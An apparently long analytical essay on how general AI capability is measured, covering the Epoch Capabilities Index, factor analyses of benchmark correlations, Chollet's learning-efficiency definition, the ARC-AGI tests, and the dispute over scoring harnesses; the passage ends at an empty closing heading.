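Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. It needs two anchors because adding ten to every capability and difficulty would not change the predicted scores, and neither would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. According to Epoch AI's pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-4 (March 2023) has 125.8 points, o1 (December 2024) 142.3, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. Scores rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and about 16 a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

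A faster rise on the index doesn't necessarily mean that capability grew faster. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase as going from 85 to 100. In both cases, assumptions in the statistical model determine the size of a unit. Points do have a definite meaning for a particular benchmark. A 17-point gain would raise a score from 50% to 85% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, or to 97% on one with a slope of 0.2.

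Other reasonable choices give different values. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human*, an independent refit, uses a larger set of benchmarks, drops eight that people find easy, and adds human results. It also scores each of a model's reasoning settings separately, whereas Epoch AI uses the model's best score on each benchmark.

### How much the benchmarks have in common

The index would be of little use if models that did well on one benchmark did badly on the next. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so the subject of a test made fairly little difference. Among the game controllers in the GVGAI competition, the average correlation between tasks was only about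 0.1.

Principal component analysis summarises such correlations. It finds the weighted sum of scores, called the first component, that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If K benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

With 12 benchmarks and a pairwise correlation of 0.79, the first principal component explains 81% of the variation in scores. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would explain about 8%. Factor analysis is a similar method that considers only the variation the benchmarks share.

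*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied both methods to scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The main analysis covers 96 model configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting) and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools, and the rest cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. A comparison with random numbers supported only one factor.

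*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five core benchmarks, and for those models the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. The table also includes three earlier analyses that Zhu cites: one by Burnell and colleagues, one by Ilić and Gignac, and one by Maimon and colleagues.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Result |
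|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | A general factor with about 66% of the variance |
| Maimon and colleagues, 2026 | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component 79% |

The number of factors ranges from one to eight partly because researchers use different rules for deciding when to keep another factor. The percentages aren't strictly comparable either, since the first component tends to explain a larger share of the variance when the set of benchmarks is small.

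### What the other factors capture

Some consistent patterns remain after the first component is removed. Krakauer's second component, which accounts for 7% of the variance, separates school arithmetic and short programming exercises from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. He calls these clusters execution and reasoning. Epoch AI calls the main remaining pattern in its data "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models (*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*).

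Krakauer also reports that after he removed the first component, 7 of the 10 correlations between his five benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had obscured, but arithmetic alone would produce nearly the same average. His first component gives almost equal weight to all five benchmarks, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero, and if one is above zero, the others must be below it on average. For K equally variable benchmarks, this makes the average correlation −1 / (K − 1), which is −0.25 for five. A different calculation, in which he removed only the trend over time, supports the clusters better. All the correlations stayed positive, but those within the two clusters were 0.90 and 0.86, compared with 0.47 between school arithmetic and graduate-level science.

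His title refers to a decline in the general factor. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. Krakauer attributes the fall to models that specialise in step-by-step reasoning. As he acknowledges, the 64% figure is very weak evidence because it rests on four models. The benchmarks were also getting too easy by then, so the remaining differences between scores may have been mostly random. When he added the models one at a time to a growing pool, the first component always accounted for more than 90% of the variance.

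Zhu tested whether the four economic benchmarks measure something that the others miss. They did not form a separate factor under the rule chosen in advance. Zhu then hid each of them in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. This small gain was statistically reliable with the best-fitting methods, but with methods based on decision trees, the average predicted better. The three factors also gave better predictions for most of the academic benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to economic work.

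That 77% is good evidence for a limited claim about measurement. Someone who knows a model's scores on eleven of these benchmarks can make a fair guess about the twelfth, even when the twelfth imitates paid work. In those cases, however, the eleven always included the other three economic benchmarks, and Zhu did not try the harder test of hiding all four at once.

### Three explanations for a common factor

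A first component describes how models differ from each other, and several causes could produce the same pattern.

Each model may have a general ability that it uses on every task, and models may differ in how much of it they have. Krakauer, following a debate in psychology, distinguishes the statistical pattern in the scores from this explanation of it. Psychologists still dispute whether any single mental capacity causes the correlations between people's test scores.

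Benchmark scores can correlate because newer models usually have more computing power, more data and better training methods, and because developers try to improve on all the main benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ in performance on almost any task, which raises correlations. Portfolios of specialist systems could produce a strong common factor in the same way. If every developer bought a separate specialist for each benchmark, and richer developers bought better ones, the scores would correlate very highly with each other and with the developers' budgets, even though no system had any general ability.

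Release dates explain a good deal of the variation in scores. In Zhu's prediction test, a model's release date and scale alone accounted for 46% of the variation in the economic scores. Adjusting all the scores for release date lowered the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of the drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 percentage points. In Krakauer's data, removing the time trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. In Ryan Kearns's 2026 thesis, which Zhu cites, removing the effect of model size from an older leaderboard lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. The common factor remained after each of these adjustments. The adjustments may also remove too much, as Zhu notes, because newer models really are better.

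**Overlapping tests.** In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson described how tests could correlate without any general ability. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each test score is the sum of 80 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests then share 64 skills on average, so their correlation averages 64/80, or 0.8. This is about as high as the correlations on Zhu's leaderboard. Language benchmarks do share many requirements, such as understanding written English, following instructions and giving the answer in the right form.

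These explanations predict different results, but leaderboards alone can't provide most of the evidence needed to choose between them. If overlap is the cause, correlations should fall as test designers remove the shared skills. If each test used only 20 of the 100 skills, the average correlation would be 0.2. If models have a general ability, correlations should stay high even between tests with little in common. Krakauer found almost no correlation (0.04) between short programming exercises and a hard test of general knowledge. That favours the overlap explanation, but the figure may be based on as few as five models.

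To separate general ability from shared scale, researchers would have to change one thing at a time. They could train models of the same size on different mixtures of data and test whether extra training in one field helps in others. The closest evidence comes from Shibaev and colleagues, who found on SWE-bench that training on one kind of coding task usually did not help with others. Ordinary models' benchmark scores might therefore rise together mainly because developers train for all the benchmarks, although broader training might help with a wider range of tasks.

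### Diverse suites and stable rankings

High correlations have a practical advantage, which is that the ranking of models hardly depends on how anyone combines the scores. A more varied suite loses this advantage. In this invented example, models A and B take two tests that disagree about which of them is better:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average | Test 2 adjusted for guessing | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
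| Model A | 80 | 40 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Model B | 70 | 48 | 59.0 | 30.7 | 50.3 |

Test 2 has four answer options, so guessing would score 25. Rescaling it so that guessing scores zero puts B ahead of A, even though what the models can do hasn't changed. If A had been better on both tests, no such rescaling could have changed the order.

Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt studied this problem in 2024 by comparing benchmark suites to elections, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. In the existing suites they examined, the more the model rankings differed between tasks, the more sensitive the overall ranking was to changes that should not matter. Arrow's theorem, which also underlies Alexander's work on comparing agents, gives a theoretical reason to expect such difficulties.

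This makes a stable ranking poor evidence of broad coverage. A suite of 50 near-copies of one test would have an extremely stable ranking. Designers who drop tests whose rankings differ from the rest will get a steadier leaderboard, but they may be dropping the tests that cover a different kind of task. Publishing the separate scores alongside the combined one would be better. Zhu also recommends this, because a single index loses information that the separate scores contain.

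### Goodman's puzzle

Even on a varied suite, a high score doesn't settle how well a system would do on tasks outside it. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) approaches this problem through a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for green things that someone examines before a certain date, say 2100, and blue things that nobody examines before then. Those emeralds are also grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after 2100.

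Reynolds doesn't suggest that anyone would describe a language model so oddly, but a model that passes a set of legal questions fits several ordinary descriptions. It may be good at legal reasoning in general, at answering questions about a text it has been given, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. These descriptions lead to the same prediction for every question in the test, but to different predictions for a request that requires the model to find the current law for itself. More questions of the same kind won't show which description is right.

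Adding domains doesn't by itself show that a model is generally capable either. Success in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning could mean that it is, or that it does well only when tasks are short, have a familiar format, resemble its training data and don't require interaction. If the tasks in all four domains share those features, adding a fifth domain whose tasks also share them won't help distinguish between the two explanations.

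Some tests could still support a general conclusion. Reynolds accepts that evidence can rule out a narrower description of a model's ability if the evaluator changes the condition that description depends on. For example, success on a long interactive task could refute the suggestion that the model copes only with short static ones. A new domain is therefore useful to the extent that it changes a condition the earlier ones shared. The concern that a model's ability may be narrower than its scores suggest is realistic, since Goddard and colleagues found that small transformers trained on a narrow range of tasks could learn new tasks within that range but failed outside it.

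Which description is simplest depends on the language, so preferring the simplest one that fits, as Legg and Hutter do when they weight environments, doesn't settle which description to use. If a language had "grue" as a basic word, "green" would need a long definition that included a date. The choice of reference machine caused the same difficulty for universal intelligence.

The original argument from breadth offered a better answer to the puzzle because it required the program itself to be simple. A strict limit on a program's size would be a reason to attribute its success to general ability, but leaderboards don't set one.

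Reynolds adds that evaluators often draw invalid conclusions by combining separate findings. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a product that uses the model. The product could still overlook an important case in 20% of its drafts. If the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the final documents will have a serious defect. Neither study measured this kind of error, so combining their percentages can't reveal it.

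Something similar has happened in practice with legal research tools, which companies advertised as free of invented content because the tools retrieve text from reliable databases. In a study that Reynolds cites, Magesh and colleagues tested two of these tools and found invented content in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

### Breadth as the goal

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think evaluators should stop looking for an ability behind the scores. They separate three ideas often combined in claims about intelligence: that a system should do well on many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent what matters (stability), and that intelligence is a real property that explains the scores (realism). They keep generality and reject stability and realism.

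Their formal argument starts with a set of tasks and a probability distribution Q over it. If f_M(t) is model M's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, the model's generality is its expected performance:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

This definition has the same structure as Legg and Hutter's measure, except that the evaluator can choose any distribution of tasks. It doesn't mention a fixed list of tasks or any hidden ability.

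Dhar and colleagues argue that generality does not depend on the other two ideas. They imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One optimises average performance across all three sports and succeeds. Another optimises for handball and badminton alone, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and can't find one that serves all three sports. The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden ability. It is less convincing about fixed lists, because the successful engineer also used one. That list happened to include polo, but the robot might still fail at a fourth sport.

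They then argue, like Hernández-Orallo, that an average alone is not enough, because it ignores how difficult the failed tasks were. Their formula is related to his:

Γ = 1 / S, where S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh

Here h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the model's average success on tasks of that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty at which it succeeds. A small spread S is supposed to indicate a general system, whose success is concentrated on the easier tasks.

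The formula can rate a more capable model as far less general. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond has an S² of 1/12 and a generality of about 3.5. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 5 has an S² of 125/12 and a generality of only 0.3, even though it can do everything the first model can and much more. The paper also doesn't reconcile Γ with E_G, its other definition of generality, which would rank the more capable model higher. Hernández-Orallo's formula avoids this problem by giving both models the highest possible generality.

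Their last argument is statistical. They claim that when a model is tested on n tasks with m examples each, the error in estimating its average performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm), which makes it √n times smaller than with one task. This claim omits a term that appears earlier in their proof. Suppose a model is perfect on half of all tasks and fails completely on the other half, so its true average is 50%. An evaluator who draws ten tasks at random will typically get an average that is off by about 16 percentage points, even with a million questions on each task. This error comes from which tasks the evaluator drew, so more questions per task can't reduce it. It shrinks only as 1/√n, so it takes about 1,000 tasks to reduce it to 1.6 points. Baxter's theorem also requires both enough tasks and enough examples of each.

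The corrected calculation still supports the main recommendation to test on many tasks, and it gives a stronger reason to count tasks instead of questions. It also helps with Goodman's puzzle when an evaluator can define a population of tasks and sample from it at random. Ordinary statistics then justify a conclusion about the average over that population, whether or not the model has a general ability. But someone still has to choose that population, and the makers of existing suites did not sample their tasks at random.

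Dhar and colleagues reply to defenders of the concept of intelligence that overlapping tasks can explain the correlations between scores, so a hidden ability adds nothing useful. They are right that the correlations don't prove that such an ability exists. But the cause of the correlations matters for predicting performance on an unfamiliar kind of task, because overlapping skills will help only if the new task also uses them.

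### Coverage from a theory of human abilities

Raji and colleagues complained that designers choose tasks for convenience when they should start from a theory. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, does start from a theory. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results. The theory puts general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning with unfamiliar material below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

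Their test has ten categories, each worth 10% of the total:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. Both models are now well behind the leading systems.

The theory gives the designers a reason to include abilities that ordinary language benchmarks leave out, such as forming lasting memories. Reynolds agrees that it can help organise a test's content, but argues that this doesn't show that AI systems have the same structure of abilities as people. There is little evidence so far that they do. Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor across 591 models, but could not clearly identify the four broader abilities they expected to find beneath it.

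Because the total is an equally weighted average, a system that could not store any new long-term memories could still score 90%. That score might be acceptable as a general description of progress, but it would be misleading about the system's fitness for a job that takes months to learn. Reynolds also notes that putting two abilities on a scale from 0 to 100 does not make a five-point gain in one equivalent to a five-point gain in the other.

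Tests designed for people may also rank AI systems wrongly. Jung and colleagues (2026), whom Reynolds cites, gave language models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality and compared the results with the models' behaviour in matching practical tasks. The two rankings differed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. Tests of memory or mathematics may not fail in this way, because models may be better at disguising attitudes than a lack of ability. To find out, researchers would need to compare scores in each of the ten categories with performance on practical tasks that depend on the same ability.

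## ARC-AGI: testing how efficiently a system learns new tasks

Even a suite with a carefully chosen list of abilities has a weakness if developers know the tasks in advance. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that they can then make a system as skilled at those tasks as they like, either by building in knowledge of the tasks or by giving it more training data. Neither necessarily makes the system better at learning other tasks.

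With enough recorded play, developers can make a program skilled at a video game by giving it a table of situations with a good action for each, and having it look up the entry most like the current situation. This method could work for any game for which developers can generate unlimited data, but a table made for one game would be useless in another. OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at Dota 2, had a milder form of this problem. It had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years but could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Once the public could play against it, people below champion level found strategies within days that beat it reliably.

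Skill is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a program, because a person who plays chess well must have learned to, while a chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers. Chollet doesn't think a longer list of tasks solves this problem. Developers know every task in the Atari suite, GLUE and SuperGLUE, so in his view these suites still measure skill at particular tasks.

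He therefore wants tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. Each question could be new to the program, but Evans had already worked out how to answer that kind of question.

This is an objection to the measurement claim. Supporters of the selection claim can answer that a complexity penalty counts against stored solutions and built-in knowledge. But Chollet also objects to preferring the shortest program, and that objection depends on how he defines intelligence.

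### A formula for learning efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full formula also weights each task by how much people value skill at it, averages over the possible courses of training, and then averages over the tasks. A course of training that fails to produce the required skill adds nothing to the score, so a system that reaches that skill only half the time scores lower.

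The other three terms are all fractions of the length of one program, the shortest that does the task well enough:

- Priors are the part of that program that the untrained system already supplies. If the program has 1,000 bits and someone who had the untrained system would need only 900 more to write it, the priors are 0.1.
- Experience is the part that the training data could supply, added up step by step. Data that repeat what the system has already learned count for nothing. If a slow learner has to see the same information ten times, it counts ten times.
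- Generalisation difficulty is the part that would still be missing for someone who had both the untrained system and the shortest program that performed perfectly in training.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task. The first has priors of 0.1, experience of 0.2 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, so its result is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 2. The second started with much more knowledge of the task. It has priors of 0.5, experience of 0.4 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.3, so its result is 0.3 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.33. A system that started with the complete solution would have a difficulty of zero, and therefore a result of zero.

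The formula's denominator serves a similar purpose to the complexity penalty, and in some ways serves it better. A limit on file size counts every bit, while the priors term counts only information that helps with the task, so irrelevant content barely lowers a large program's score. The experience term also counts information gained through training, which Llopart's limit on the learning algorithm does not count.

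However, nobody can calculate these terms, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. Someone also has to choose the range of tasks. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people and rejects the idea of a universal scale, because he thinks human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route.

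In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) tried to make generalisation difficulty computable. They write every solution as a network of ready-made software components, such as one that searches the web and one that saves a file, so they can compare the structure of two programs without running either. They base a task's difficulty on how much its solution differs from similar ones in the training set. This gives a number, but it depends on which components are available. Two programs can also do the same job with different structures, and the researchers have to restrict the components to make this less common.

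### When the shortest program fails

Chollet uses three labelled points on a line to show that the shortest program can be a bad choice. A system trains on the first two points and then has to label the third.

| Point | Correct label | Shortest program: "x > 0" | Nearest stored point |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −0.75 (training) | False | False | False |
| x = 0.15 (training) | True | True | True |
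| x = −0.1 (new) | True | False | True |

The rule "x > 0" is about as short as a program can be, and it fits both training points, but it fails on the third point. The other program stores the training points and copies the label of whichever is closer. The third point is 0.25 away from the point labeled true and 0.65 away from the one labeled false, so this program gets it right, but it is longer than the rule.

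Chollet argues that the shortest program leaves out any information that past cases didn't require, though some of it may be useful later. A program that prepares for an uncertain future therefore has to be longer.

The example refutes the idea that, of all the programs that fit the training data, the shortest must do best on new data, so any version of the selection claim that relies on this idea is wrong. But a single example can't show that longer programs usually do better. If the third point's correct label had been false, "x > 0" would have been right and the stored points would have given the wrong answer. The rule "x > −0.3" also gives the same labels as the stored points and is only slightly longer than "x > 0", so a good answer doesn't require storing the data.

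A defender can also argue that the objection depends on whether the penalty covers only the learning algorithm's code or also the data it stores. Copying the label of the nearest stored point is a learning algorithm with short code, and only its stored data grow. Llopart's size limit would not count those data, but Schmidhuber's formula would, so the objection is stronger against Schmidhuber's formula.

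How the search scores its candidates also matters. "x > 0" looks perfect only because the score covers the two points the search has already seen. AutoML-Zero scored programs on new examples, after they had learned from others. If the search did this across many problems of this kind, a fixed "x > 0" would fail whenever the boundary was somewhere else, and a short program that kept its data could score higher.

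A third reply is that a learner can consider many programs at once and give the shorter ones more weight, as AIXI does. It might still mislabel the third point, but it would then drop "x > 0" and rely on the remaining programs, so its early preference for a short program would do little lasting harm.

Chollet's definition also has the awkward consequence that a system can get no credit for discovering a scientific law. Suppose a system studies records of falling objects and finds the shortest law that fits them, and this law predicts every later fall. Because the shortest program from training still works, the generalisation difficulty is zero, even if no other system could have found the law. Chollet accepts that such a task involves no generalisation in his sense. His position is consistent, but it excludes much of what people admire in science.

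### The first ARC test

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, as a test to go with the definition. Each task has an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then receives another first grid and has to produce the matching second grid, with the right size and every cell correct. The rule in one task is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another it is to extend a diagonal line that bounces off red obstacles.

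The benchmark had 1,000 tasks: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 kept private. Chollet wanted them to require only knowledge that people have from birth or very early childhood, such as the idea of an object, small numbers, basic geometry and the idea that things can have goals. The tasks use no language. People made most of them by hand, because a developer could reverse-engineer a program that generated them.

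These rules control some of the terms in his formula. Every test-taker gets the same few examples, and the private tasks are new to developers. But the score is the share of tasks solved, without dividing by priors or experience. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. Language models have trained on a huge amount of text, so by that standard their scores are hard to interpret, although it's unclear how much of that text helps with coloured grids.

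He also acknowledged that he had no measure of how much generalisation the tasks required, and no evidence that a high score predicted success at anything else. He noted that many tasks might rely on the same ideas, which could allow shortcuts. He called his hopes for the test "highly speculative" and compared them to the mistaken hope in the 1970s that a chess champion would need broad intelligence.

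Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 until 2024, even as larger models and more training data raised their scores on most other benchmarks. Progress came from models that reason at length before answering. A forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), reports that o3-preview, an OpenAI model from December 2024, scored 75% at $200 per task and 88% at more than $1,000. Less than a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.49 per task, about 400 times less.

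OpenAI told ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, that it had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The rules have always allowed practice on the public training tasks, but the test score doesn't account for this practice, which the formula would count as experience.

### Harder puzzles and a limit on cost

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. A task may combine several rules or require applying a rule differently depending on context. The designers tested people more thoroughly than before and found that people with no training could solve every task.

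OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%. Nobody had limited the size or training data of these models.

The annual ARC competition limits entrants to $50 of computing for 120 evaluation tasks, or about $0.42 each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. The limit covers computing during the test but not training beforehand. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, and the best scored 24% at $0.20 per task. The winners, who worked at Nvidia, combined a fine-tuned language model with a large collection of generated puzzles. Chollet had tried to design the tasks so that even unlimited practice of this kind wouldn't produce high scores. No team in 2024 or 2025 reached the 85% needed for the grand prize.

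### CompressARC and the Tiny Recursive Model

Two small systems from 2025 are closer to what the original argument had in mind. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu at Carnegie Mellon University, learns each puzzle by compressing it. It has no pretraining and does not use ARC's training tasks. For every puzzle, it starts with a new random network of 76,000 weights and works as follows:

1. The network receives a code, which is a set of adjustable numbers, and tries to produce all the grids in the puzzle from it.
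2. Training reduces the number of bits needed to specify the code, plus the bits needed to correct the network's errors on the grids that the puzzle shows.
3. The network also produces a grid for the missing answer. Nothing corrects that grid directly, so it depends on whatever patterns the network has found in the others.

CompressARC looks for a short description of a puzzle's known grids. If the grids share a rule, using that rule shortens the description, and the same rule can then fill in the answer. CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% in ARC-AGI-2, taking roughly 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card.

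This is good evidence that a preference for short descriptions can produce some generalisation, even from three or four examples. Chollet had said he did not expect the simplest program that fits the examples to do well on the test grid, and CompressARC's failure on 80% of tasks is consistent with that. But this doesn't prove him right, because CompressARC may have failed the search condition. On many of those tasks, gradient descent may have missed a shorter description that would have given the right answer.

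The researchers also built much knowledge into the network's design. For example, it treats the colours as interchangeable and has operations for moving information across a grid in different directions. This makes rules that suit ARC easy to express. It is the reference-machine problem again, since a different design would give different rules short descriptions.

The network's objective and design force it to generalise, not its small number of weights. At two bytes each, its 76,000 weights take up 152 kB, while the known grids of a typical task, with about 90 cells per grid and ten possible colours per cell, take up less than 0.3 kB. The network is therefore more than 500 times as large as the puzzle, which leaves enough room to memorise it.

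The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung, has 7 million weights and does train on other puzzles. It keeps a draft answer and a separate set of numbers that serve as working memory. A two-layer network updates the working memory several times, revises the answer, then repeats the process. TRM uses the same weights for every step, whereas a larger network might have separate layers for each.

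TRM trains on ARC's public puzzles and on the worked examples from the test puzzles. Its training data includes about 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours changed or the grid rotated. It scored about 45% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2. On ARC Prize's semi-private tasks, which the foundation doesn't publish but sends to companies' models during testing, it scored 40% and 6.2%.

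Jolicoeur-Martineau found that the small size helped. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, with only 1,000 to train on, a two-layer version solved 87.4% and a four-layer version with fewer repetitions solved 79.5%. She attributes the difference to overfitting, in which the larger network fits the training puzzles too closely. Limiting size can improve generalisation when data are scarce. Larger transformers did better in the experiments by Kirsch and colleagues, but they had thousands of tasks and had to learn a learning procedure. TRM starts with one, gradient descent, and uses it to learn each new ARC task, as Dreamer does with each new game.

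The table compares costs, including figures for large 2025 models from ARC Prize.

| System | Test | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 75% | $200 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 75% | $0.49 |
| TRM | ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | $1.76 |
| Claude Opus 4 | ARC-AGI-2 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| o3, high reasoning effort | ARC-AGI-2 | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| TRM | ARC-AGI-2 | 6.2% | $2.10 |
| 2025 competition winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 |

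TRM is tiny, but it cost more per task than every large model in the table except o3-preview. This is mainly because its cost includes training for the test, while a company spreads the cost of training a large model over all its customers. CompressARC's 20-minute run uses perhaps one or two cents' worth of electricity, not counting the price of the graphics card.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots cost against score because ARC Prize considers using few resources part of intelligence. Chollet's formula counts information, not money, although he suggests that other versions could include computing, time, energy or risk. A model can become 400 times cheaper to run without needing any less knowledge or training.

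### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with turn-based games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games are new and require only the basic knowledge assumed by the earlier ARC tests, whereas AI GameStore adapts games that people already play for fun.

The scoring accounts for how many actions a player needs, so it measures part of what Chollet means by experience. In 2019 he proposed a similar test in which the system could keep asking for new examples and its score would depend on how much feedback it needed.

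To set a human baseline, the designers tested about 500 members of the public who were not chosen for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. Because this leaves out people who failed the level, it probably represents someone better than average.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, although people could solve every game. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on its harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

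### Two harnesses

The argument about harnesses had started in July. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness prevented GPT-5.6 Sol from building on what it had learned. According to the website Noqta, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and deleted the oldest part of the conversation once the total exceeded about 175,000 characters. For example, the model could see that it had moved a purple block, but not its reason for trying that move.

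OpenAI made two changes. It kept the model's reasoning from one turn to the next, and it used compaction, which condenses the older parts of a long conversation so that the model can still use them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for preserving reasoning and condensing conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort. The costs here are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

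| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness and very little with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW also criticises a popular comparison, which it had itself published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on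 that harness, which is still a very large gain.

Neither harness gives the model knowledge of the games, so the 99.9% does not reflect skill gained in the first way Chollet describes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a harness that does contain such knowledge, the foundation's own "Human Intelligence Harness", which has as much human intelligence built in as possible. It scored 95.3% on the public games in April 2026, within weeks of the release, when leading models were still below 1% on the semi-private ones. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, scored 5.2% on the public games in May.

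The right harness depends on what people want to know. A person who lost all their thoughts after every move would also struggle to learn a game over hundreds of turns, so the adapter is the better test of whether Astra, as customers use it, can learn a new game. The Standard harness also tests whether a model can decide what to write down, and it is the fairer way to compare companies. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should solve the games with the Standard harness.

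### What the scores mean

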